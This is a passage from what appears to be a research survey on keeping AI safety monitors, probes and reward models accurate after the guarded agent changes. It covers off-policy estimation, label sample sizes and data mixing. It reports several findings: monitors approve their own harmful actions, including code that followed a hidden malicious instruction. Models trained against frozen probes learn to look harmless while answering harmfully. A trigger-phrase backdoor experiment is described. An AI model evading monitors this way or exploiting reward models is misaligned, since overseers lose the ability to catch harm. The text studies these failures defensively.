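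In a separate test on the simulated robot Hopper, Goli and colleagues varied the session length. Importance sampling had the second-smallest error of six methods at 128 steps but the second-largest at 1,000. Every method became less accurate as sessions grew longer. Fitted Q evaluation had the largest error at every length, although it was among the better methods in the study by Voloshin and colleagues. Differences in implementation may explain some of the disagreement, since Fu and colleagues found that two versions of the method performed differently on the same tasks.

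Some researchers therefore report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four, because each has a different balance of bias and noise. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since all four use the same logs and may share the same gaps. These benchmarks also estimate a policy's reward in simulated tasks, not a monitor's recall. Estimating recall for a language model agent may be harder, because harmful actions are rare and each action has many tokens.

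### When a monitor judges its own actions

All the estimators that use old labels assume that the monitor is equally accurate on an action regardless of which policy took it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this assumption can fail when a language model judges its own work, such as when a coding agent reviews its own changes before submitting them.

The researchers presented actions to the monitor in three ways. In a fresh context, the user supplies the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and the rating in one response. They compared ratings of actions the model had generated with ratings of actions from other sources.

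In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench collection and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The table shows the AUROC for separating working patches from failing ones.

| How the monitor saw the patch | Another model's patch | Its own patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Not reported | 0.99 |
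| Previous turn | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.99 | 0.89 |

If the scores of good and bad patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch 90% of bad patches while flagging 2% of good ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it has to flag 33% of good patches to catch the same share of bad ones.

The two columns differ in the monitor as well as in who wrote the patch. According to the description of the plotted ratings, GPT-5 wrote the code and either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 judged it. Comparing the formats within the last column avoids this problem. A wider test paired many models as writers and judges, and the bias was strongest when a model judged its own code.

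The monitor rated its own failing patches too generously. Its ratings of working patches rose less, so the two became harder to tell apart. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the repository. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

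The mismatch here is in the test data. The researchers prompted these monitors rather than training them on labelled actions from another policy, so an old training set could not have caused the drop. It would be a mistake to expect a monitor that reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on a fixed collection of other models' patches to do as well when it reviews its own patches. Importance weights would not correct this, because they change how much each patch counts but not the rating it received.

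Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action to a fresh context, which largely avoids the problem. Their tests used simple prompts and included few actions that models had taken without being steered into misbehaviour, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in long, real sessions. In one set of computer-use scenarios, the bias also appeared for actions the monitor had not generated.

### Held-out accuracy and the deployed policy

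In the Swimmer task from *Certified Safety Curation*, a safety value with near-perfect held-out accuracy still led to an unsafe policy. The researchers trained the value on comparisons of short clips, used it to select whole recorded trajectories, and trained the policy to imitate those trajectories.

The accuracy test was relatively easy, because each pair contained one clip from the safest quarter and one from the most dangerous quarter. Other checks on the data also looked good. Safety values trained from different random starting points agreed more closely on Swimmer than on any other task, and only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, against a limit of 25%. But none of these checks involved running the policy, whose imitation errors can compound as it runs.

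Swimmer was the only one of the nine tasks in this analysis where the policy exceeded its budget. The policy's average cost on Swimmer, 58.9, is very uncertain, with a 95% margin of error of 62 across five training runs. The study therefore shows that high held-out accuracy doesn't ensure a safe policy, but it has too few failures to show that accuracy is uninformative. It also measured the policy's safety rather than the monitor's accuracy on a new policy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a monitor loses when it judges one.

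The researchers therefore also ran the trained policies and recorded whether each episode exceeded its budget. Across 15 tasks, the estimated chance of exceeding the budget was 22.4% for policies trained on the selected data and 62.7% for policies that imitated all the recordings.

### How many fresh samples a test needs

In a sound test, the new policy acts while the monitor and its threshold stay fixed, and people or a trusted process label a random sample of the actions. The monitor should receive each action exactly as it will in use. Dangerous agents can be tested in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions do no real damage, although they may behave differently there.

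Because the sample comes from the guarded policy, the developer can count mistakes without weighting them, which takes many fewer labels. In one calculation, *Certified Safety Curation* needed about 6,700 labels for a guarantee on a weighted average, with weights between 0.14 and 7.4. Its guarantee on an unweighted count used 200 labels.

Suppose people label 3,000 random actions by the new agent and find two harmful ones that the monitor missed. The estimated share of the agent's actions that are harmful and missed is 0.067%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.008% to 0.24%, a thirtyfold range. The interval excludes any rate at which two or fewer misses, or two or more, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.24%, the developer would expect 7.2 misses and would see two or fewer 2.5% of the time. At 0.008%, the developer would expect 0.24 misses and would see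 two or more 2.5% of the time.

If the developer finds no misses in n actions, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

With 3,000 labeled actions and no misses, the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate is 0.1%. Showing that it misses fewer than one harmful action in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labeled actions, again with no misses.

Measuring recall requires harmful cases. If the monitor catches all 20 harmful actions in a test, the developer can be 95% confident only that its recall is at least 86%. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 95% takes 59 harmful cases without a miss, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. If only 100 actions in a million are harmful, the developer would have to label about 590,000 randomly sampled actions to find 59 harmful ones.

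Labelling flagged and unflagged actions separately is more efficient. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of the new agent's actions, and labellers find that 9% of those are harmful. The harmful actions it catches are then 0.09% of all actions. If labellers also check 3,000 random unflagged actions and find none harmful, up to 0.1% of unflagged actions could still be harmful, so recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the developer would need to have about 30,000 unflagged actions labelled, with none found harmful.

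Instructing the new model to misbehave produces harmful cases with much less effort, but they may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones, as the requested lies in the FAR.AI study were. A developer should therefore report recall on requested misbehaviour separately and not assume it applies to ordinary use.

These sample sizes also assume independent actions, but actions from the same session resemble each other. Suppose the 3,000 actions come from 60 sessions of 50 actions each, and the monitor's mistakes within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, so the sample is worth only about 500 independent actions. With no misses, the upper limit would be roughly 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Labelling a few actions from each of many sessions gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels.

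## Does mixing data from the old and new policies repair the monitor?

Developers can use labels on the new policy's actions to train the monitor as well as test it, as long as they keep the training and test sets separate. They usually have far fewer new labels than old ones, so the obvious plan is to add the new labels to the old training set and retrain the monitor on the combined set. A simple calculation supports this plan, and similar methods have worked well in robotics and RLHF. But most of those experiments measured the performance of a policy trained on mixed data, and only a few measured the accuracy of a monitor or reward model.

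### A small share of new data limits the importance weights

Suppose a share s of the training examples comes from the guarded policy q and the rest from the data policy p. The training distribution is then

m(a) = (1 − s) · p(a) + s · q(a).

The first term is never negative, so m(a) is at least s · q(a), and therefore

q(a) / m(a) ≤ 1/s.

If 5% of the data comes from the new policy, no action can have an importance weight above 20, even one the old policy never took.

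The table shows how quickly mixing the data helps for the three-action coding agent, whose action C (changing access) had a weight of 300. The last column applies Ge and colleagues' formula to a monitor that learns a separate parameter for each action. It compares the number of labels needed to reach a given loss on the new agent with the number needed if the agent had not changed.

| Share of data from the new agent | Limit on any weight | Weight of action C | Labels needed |
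|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 300 | 101 times as many |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 26 times |
| 5% | 20 | 18.8 | 7 times |
| 20% | 5 | 4.9 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few percent, which is encouraging for a developer who can afford only a few new labels.

The limit also guarantees that the monitor's error rate on the new agent is at most 1/s times its error rate on the mixture. With s = 5%, an error rate below 0.1% on the mixture means the error rate on the new agent is below 2%.

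### What the limit does not provide

The guarantee is useful only if the monitor's error on the mixture is very low, and adding data does not ensure that. Suppose that after retraining, the monitor is still always wrong about C and 99% accurate on the other actions. Its error rate on a mixture with 5% new data is 2.6%, which may look acceptable, but its error rate on the new agent's actions is 30.7%. Developers should therefore report accuracy on those actions separately.

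Adding data from the new policy may not change a monitor that is too simple. In the earlier script example, the monitor can only learn rules with a single length cut-off, and the rule that suits the old agent is wrong about most of the new agent's scripts. That rule still makes the fewest mistakes on the training data when 5% or even 50% of the scripts are new. The best rule changes only when new scripts make up more than 58% of the data.

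The limit also doesn't determine how many harmful examples the mixture contains. If 100 in a million of the new agent's actions are harmful, a training set of 100,000 examples with 5% new data contains 5,000 new actions. The expected number of harmful actions among them is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that there are none. No weight exceeds 20, but the monitor probably has no example of the new agent's misbehaviour to learn from.

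The limit applies only to policies in the mixture. If a developer gives each of k policies an equal share, no weight for any of them exceeds k, but the next policy may do something that none of them did.

### Repeating the process

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects new data again each time the policy changes. Ross and colleagues designed it for a policy that learns to copy an expert:

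1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learned policy performs the task and gets into situations that the expert never reached.
3. The expert provides the right action for each of these situations.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

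In one test, the learner steered a kart around a video game track that it could fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. When a human expert drove every lap, adding laps did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were all much alike and gave the learner little help in recovering from its own mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method that mixed successive policies, instead of their data, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

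The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against them. With DAgger, the policy got stuck while collecting data, the expert labeled those situations, and the policy learned to get free.

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies does almost as well in the situations it reaches as the best single policy does on the data from all rounds. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the length of the task. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which deep networks do not generally have. The guarantee is also weak if no single policy can do well in all the situations, which is the same problem that the monitor with only one length cut-off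 had.

One round of new labels can be enough for a monitor that only observes, as long as the guarded policy stays the same. More rounds are needed if the monitor influences the policy, either by blocking actions or by supplying the reward in training.

Collecting data from an untested policy can be dangerous. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) proposes SafeDAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a separate safety policy returns control to the reference driver when it is unsafe for the learner to drive. This allows longer drives without crashes and is meant to reduce the number of labels the reference driver must provide. A developer can do something similar with a coding agent by blocking a dangerous command but still recording and labelling it.

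### Four rounds of RLHF

Standard online RLHF works much like DAgger. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, in each round the developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, pools them with all the earlier comparisons, refits the reward model on the whole set and trains the policy again.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether data from earlier rounds are worth keeping. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on those preferences had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts using the latest policy's responses, trained a reward model, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The main comparison varied only the reward model's training data.

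| Data used in round four | Comparisons | Share from the latest round | Gold score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | About 1,000 | 100% | Much better than after one round |
| Equal samples from all rounds | About 1,000 | 25% | Slightly better than with the latest round only |
| All rounds joined | About 4,000 | 25% | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the supervised model |

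All three methods prevented the worst overoptimisation. After the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. After four rounds, it stayed positive with any of the three datasets.

Joining all the data worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons. Mixing barely helped in the first two rows of the table, which are a fairer test because their datasets are the same size. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the success of joining to the larger training set. In experiments by Gao and colleagues with different models, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The increase from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons may therefore have mattered more than which policy wrote the responses.

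To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train another reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone. If it did no better than the one trained on the joined data, old comparisons would be as useful as new ones. If it did much better, joining the data would mainly reduce the number of new labels needed.

The fixed-size result shows that replacing three quarters of the latest comparisons with older ones did no harm. This may be because each round trained a new policy from the supervised model, so the policy started out writing the kind of responses found in the oldest data. A monitor for an agent that no longer behaves like its predecessor might benefit less from old examples.

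Wolf and colleagues also put the reward models' scores and the gold model's scores on the same scale and measured the distance between their distributions. The distance increased as policies moved far from the supervised model, most rapidly in the first round. In the final round, it was consistently low for reward models trained only on the latest comparisons. But two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still rank the responses differently, so the distance can't be used to determine which dataset produced the most accurate reward model.

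Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Repeated retraining would stabilise if the policy trained against a reward model produced data that led to the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a proof that this happens under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only a little. Training with PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, so another round may produce new errors for the policy to exploit.

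### Combining old reward models and restarting the policy

Training on all the data takes more compute with every round, so Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from earlier rounds instead. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters into a single model.

With the smaller reward models, none of these methods worked as well as joining the data. Averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest reward model alone, and it required running every model during training. Averaging the parameters avoided this requirement but performed about the same. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to joining the data. This suggests that combining monitors could work better with larger models, but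 two small sizes are too few to tell whether the trend continues.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, training could not recover from early overoptimisation, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's parameters before and after training gave steady improvement but could not recover runs that had gone badly wrong.

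A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has learned to exploit the old reward model. If a developer finds that training has taught an agent to evade a monitor, returning to an earlier version of the agent may be safer than training the current one against a repaired monitor.

New data can also lack the contrast that a reward model needs. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies how RLHF can amplify an unwanted bias in a model's responses. In one experiment, the researchers used the best policy from the previous round to generate four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added these rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy.

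The bias grew more slowly in later rounds, but the policy's win rate also improved less. The best policy already showed the bias in almost every response, so most new pairs contained two biased responses and gave no information about whether the bias was good or bad. These pairs helped only by diluting the older pairs in which the biased response was preferred. If the judge had penalized the bias, the new pairs would have diluted that useful signal too.

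### Retraining a reward model for successive products

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained reward models for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the underlying language model. As it collected new preferences, it retrained the reward model on all those gathered so far.

The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators about which of two responses was better. Guessing would give 50%.

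| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model was right only 56% to 62% of the time on batches newer than its training data. Retraining the model with a newer batch included raised its accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%, and its accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar but weaker for conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves, where accuracy was 50% to 55% on newer batches and 61% to 67% after retraining.

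This is more direct evidence than a policy's gold score because it measures the reward model's own accuracy. The amount of data alone can't explain the improvement. If it could, each retrained model should also have done better on batches it had not yet seen, but the October model was no better on the November batch than the September model. Only the November model's 61.9% on the December batch suggests some general improvement.

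However, the losses could also have causes other than the new policy, since users, topics and the annotators' questions changed over time. Some of the compared responses came from a pool of models or from prompts for rewriting earlier answers, rather than from the latest policy. These reward models also scored how engaging a response was, not whether it was dangerous.

Nie and colleagues think their old and new batches worked well together because the annotation guidelines stayed consistent. A safety team that redefines what counts as harmful would have to relabel its old examples, or the mixture would contain contradictory labels.

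Noisy test labels can also hide an improvement. In a separate experiment, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on comparisons where three annotators agreed. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each comparison, accuracy stayed at 59.0%. A developer who tests a retrained monitor against single, unreliable labels could wrongly conclude that the new data did not help.

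Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimisation within a single development cycle. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but one trained on internal testers' conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, while the other main measure hardly changed. The company now aims for a win rate of about 60%, stays below 65%, and treats a large difference between the two reward models' results as a warning.

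### A few new examples among hundreds of old ones

Safety teams may have only a handful of real cases of misbehaviour by a new model. A small, informal experiment with probes simulated this situation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered trivia questions and was instructed to add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a trigger string. Ordinary answers were the examples of good behaviour. The on-policy bad examples were answers in which the model added the phrase in response to the trigger. The off-policy bad examples were ordinary answers with the phrase added by hand.

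The training set had 313 good and 313 bad examples. The experimenter replaced up to 30 of the off-policy bad examples with on-policy ones and measured AUROC on other on-policy examples, averaging over 100 random splits. A second version used a 14-billion-parameter model that gave wrong answers after the trigger. Its off-policy bad examples came from an instruction to answer incorrectly.

How much on-policy examples helped depended on which part of the response the probe used. When the probe averaged activations over the whole response, it often reached a perfect AUROC even if all its bad training examples were off-policy. This is unsurprising for the added phrase, which the probe could recognise directly, but it also happened with wrong answers at the model's final layer. Where the AUROC was not already perfect, replacing a few off-policy examples with on-policy ones improved it modestly.

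When the probe could use only the first five tokens, off-policy examples often made it worse. In the test with the added phrase, a probe trained on five good and five bad on-policy examples beat one trained on the same five bad examples plus 308 off-policy bad ones and 313 good ones.

This result occurs because the activations at a token in this kind of language model depend only on the text up to that point. For the first five tokens, an answer with a phrase added at the end is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary answer, so the 308 off-policy examples are in effect good examples labelled as bad. The on-policy examples differ from ordinary answers even in those tokens because their prompts contain the trigger.

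Every on-policy bad example contained the same trigger string, which limits what the experiment can show about real monitors. The probe may have learned to recognise the trigger rather than the intention to misbehave. Five examples may be enough to learn a fixed string but far too few to learn misbehaviour that takes many forms.

A developer who suspects that the old examples outweigh the new ones could give the new ones more weight. Counting each of the five bad examples from the new policy about 62 times would give them as much total weight as the 308 from the old policy. But the result would depend heavily on five examples, any of which might be unusual or mislabelled. To find out whether the old examples help, the developer could train one probe on old data, one on new data and one on both, then compare all three on held-out new cases.

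*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* recommends an on-policy detector when the fine-tuning data are on-policy. However, it compared detectors trained on either on-policy or off-policy text, not on a mixture of the two.

### When a probe needs new activations but not new text

Duan used no new labels to repair probes that were outdated after routine updates. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies a harder case, in which training rewards the model for scoring well on the probe.

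The researchers first trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. They then took models that complied with harmful requests and fine-tuned them so that the probe would score their activations as harmless. When the probe was kept frozen, the models learned to get harmless scores while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful behaviour fell substantially. For example, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" instead of explaining how to make a bomb.

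Every update used the same 1,500 labelled responses, which the current model processed again to produce new activations. A probe trained from scratch at the end separated harmful from harmless text about as well as one trained on the original model.

This method takes much less work than labelling new responses, but it gives the probe no examples of misbehaviour missing from the old texts. A developer could therefore try it first, then label new responses if the updated probe still misses the new model's misbehaviour.

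### Half-and-half mixtures for training policies

Much of the case for equal mixtures comes from reinforcement learning. RLPD, or reinforcement learning with prior data (Ball and colleagues, 2023), takes half of each training batch from an old log and half from the agent's own experience, so the agent's share stays at 50% however large the log is. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that equal halves generally performed best and were the most stable. Balanced replay (Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how closely each logged step resembles the agent's current behaviour and draws similar steps more often.

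Both methods train a critic on the mixture, but they count as successful if the agent earns more reward. A critic can help the agent do this even if its value estimates are poor, as long as it ranks the best action highest. These results therefore don't show that an equal mixture makes a critic accurate enough to serve as a monitor.

The evidence from language models has the same limitation. Li and Khashabi used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their on-policy responses came from the model before DPO, and their off-policy responses came from other models. Every method used the same number of pairs. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

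| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

Mixing was clearly better here with the same amount of data, unlike in the fixed-size test by Wolf and colleagues. Equal shares also worked better than other ratios. This may be partly because the two sources helped with different tasks. For Llama, on-policy data gave better results than off-policy data in mathematics (by 5.7 percentage points) and coding (by 7.0), but worse results in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3).

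The quality of the off-policy responses also mattered. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself by asking for variety or making its word choices more random, but this lowered the quality of the responses and produced worse policies. Keeping only the best 40% of off-policy pairs improved the mixture further. A policy benefits from seeing answers better than its own, which a collection that includes GPT-4's responses can provide, but a monitor needs examples of the mistakes that the guarded policy makes.

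### Old and new examples in both classes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that a good mixture depends on more than the overall ratio of old to new data. They also trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO, using responses from the model itself and from a pool of other models. Pairs with one response from each source beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, averaged over several benchmarks.

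They then kept the equal ratio but changed which source supplied the preferred responses.

| Source of the preferred response | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Sometimes the model itself, sometimes another model | 29.4 |
| Always the model itself | 23.4 |
| Always another model | 15.9 |

He et al. suggest that when one source supplies all the preferred or all the rejected responses, a model can learn superficial signs of who wrote a response instead of what makes it good. The lowest score probably also arises because DPO keeps making the model's own way of writing less likely when the rejected response is always its own. This second cause would not affect a monitor.

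A monitor can take the same shortcut as the lie detectors that Lin and colleagues studied. Ordinary data collection makes this likely, because a new agent's harmless actions are easier to collect than its rare harmful ones.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful commands from the old agent, and adds 10,000 harmless commands from the new one. In the combined data, 9% of the old agent's commands are harmful and none of the new agent's are. If the monitor can recognise the new agent's style, it can reduce its training loss by giving all of that agent's commands low scores. It would then raise fewer false alarms and seem to have improved, but it could miss more of the new agent's harmful commands than before.

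To avoid this, the developer needs harmful examples from the new agent as well. The developer can get them by instructing the agent to misbehave in a sandbox, although requested misbehaviour may be easier to recognise than spontaneous misbehaviour. The developer can also check for the shortcut by rewriting some of the old agent's harmful commands in the new agent's style, without changing what they do. If the monitor's scores for these commands fall sharply, it has learned to treat the new agent's style as a sign of safety.

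## What can be done without new labels?

A developer who replaces an agent can log thousands of the new agent's actions in a day, but finding and labelling the few harmful ones may take months. Until then, the developer has the old labelled data, the new agent's unlabelled actions and often the probability that each agent assigns to any action. With these, the developer can reweight the old data, adapt the monitor to the new actions, or detect unfamiliar actions and send them to a stronger reviewer. Duan's method of realigning activations also needs no labels, but it works only for probes, and conservative penalties such as the one in CQL are designed for critics.

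### Refitting a reward model on reweighted comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues proposed off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM) because the best reward model for the supervised model's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's. Their method reuses the original comparisons:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses, using the current reward model.
2. For each old comparison, compute how likely the two responses are under the current policy πⁱ and under the supervised model π¹.
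3. Refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving each one a weight based on these probabilities.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value network and optimiser, and repeat.

The importance weight of a comparison is

w = πⁱ(a_w|s) · πⁱ(a_l|s) / ( π¹(a_w|s) · π¹(a_l|s) ).

The judge's verdict doesn't appear in the formula because it depends only on the two responses, not on which policy wrote them.

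The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than a reference response. The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO.

| Task and model | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
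| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains in summarisation are large. Longer training doesn't explain them, because standard PPO and the three-round method both used 300,000 responses. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, the win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward model training increased the running time by about a fifth.

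### How much do the weights contribute?

Raw importance weights vary enormously for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in all the language model experiments. They replaced the denominator with a mixture, 0.9 times the old probability plus 0.1 times the new one, which keeps the ratio below 10. They then raised the ratio to the power 0.001, so no comparison can have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002.

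The next table shows how this affects a pair of responses. The last column uses the largest exponent tested, 0.03, without the mixture.

| Raw weight of the pair | Weight in the main experiments | Weight with exponent 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.912 | 0.063 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.977 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.002 | 2.0 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 1.002 | 16 |

Even across this range, the largest weight in the main experiments is 10% above the smallest, and the effective sample size is at least 99.7% of the data. In the three-action example, the raw weights make an access change count 540 times as much as a file read, while the flattened weights make it count 0.3% more. A reward model fitted with such flattened weights should be almost the same as one fitted without them.

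The other experiments also provide little evidence that the weights matter. Single runs without the mixture, using exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, had win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the correction caused the gain, changing its strength thirtyfold should have produced some trend.

Much of the gain seems to come from step 4. In another single run, PPO reached 59.6%. Resetting only the value network and optimiser gave 60.0%. Moving the KL reference to the current policy, while keeping the original reward model, gave 67.5%, and the full two-round method gave 68.6%. The new reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of almost 3 points for PPO and the two-round method. The three-round method reached 71.7%, so refitting may add some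 further benefit.

Later work by Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the KL reference leads training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy change the reward little and the reward model is more accurate. This could explain the improvement without the weights. Refitting could also help without them, because a second reward model trained on the same comparisons makes some different mistakes, so the policy is no longer rewarded for exploiting mistakes that only the first model made. Repeating the full method with every weight set to 1 would test these explanations, but the published ablations do not include that run.

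The clearest evidence that the weights work is still the two-dimensional demonstration, which used them without flattening them and measured the reward model's accuracy directly. The language model experiments measured only the policy's win rate. Anyone applying the method to a monitor of long outputs has to choose between strong weights, which let a few examples dominate, and weak ones, which correct almost nothing.

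### Making old and new data look alike inside the model

A reward model can also learn from the new policy's outputs when none are labelled as good or bad. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a language model so that its internal representation of an input, called an embedding, no longer reveals whether the input came from the labelled or the unlabelled data. If the embeddings of both kinds of data are similar, a rule learned on the labelled data may also work on the unlabelled data.

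Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to the language model. One is the usual reward r, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs. The other is a number d that helps measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are:

L = E_old[ d ] − E_new[ d ].

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts d to make L as large as possible, with a penalty that keeps d's slope close to 1. With the slope limited to 1, the largest possible L is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. If all the old embeddings were at 3 on a line and all the new ones at 0, this distance would be 3. The second step adjusts the language model to make L small.

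Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a small Gemma model on four changes of data. The last column shows the result of training on labels from the target data, which DIAL never sees.

| Labelled data | Target data | Measure | Old labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers from Reddit | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Answers rewritten in formal English | The original posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
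| Ten safety comparisons | The rest of the same dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Short fragments of student essays | Whole essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closed the whole gap for translations, which change the wording but not the content or labels. It closed only about a seventh of the gap for whole essays, which differ much more from the labelled fragments.

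Wu and Choudhury also tried adapting the reward model without labels while the policy was changing. They trained a policy with PPO to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse dangerous ones. After each pass through the data, they sampled the policy's latest responses and adapted the reward model to them. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. This is encouraging, but they measured the policy's behaviour, not the reward model's accuracy. The four experiments in the table measured accuracy, but with a fixed policy.

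### When matching the data goes wrong

Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the target data is at most the error on the labelled data plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how quickly the reward can change. For matching embeddings to be useful, inputs with similar embeddings must also deserve similar labels, and unlabelled data cannot show whether they do.

For example, half of an old agent's scripts might be long and harmful and the other half short and harmless, while the reverse is true for the new agent. A model that represents only length gives both agents the same distribution of embeddings. The distance between them is then zero, and so is the model's error on the old data, but it misclassifies every script the new agent writes. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can take such shortcuts and suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

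Matching the new data to the old also causes errors when harm occurs at a different rate in the new data. If 10% of the old training examples are harmful but only 0.01% of the new agent's actions are, matching the two distributions perfectly places 10% of the new actions among the old harmful ones, and nearly all of those will be false alarms. DIAL's preference experiments avoided this because every comparison contains one better and one worse response, so the classes are always balanced. A developer adapting a safety monitor would have to balance the classes too, which is hard without labels.

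### Generating labels from the new policy's own answers

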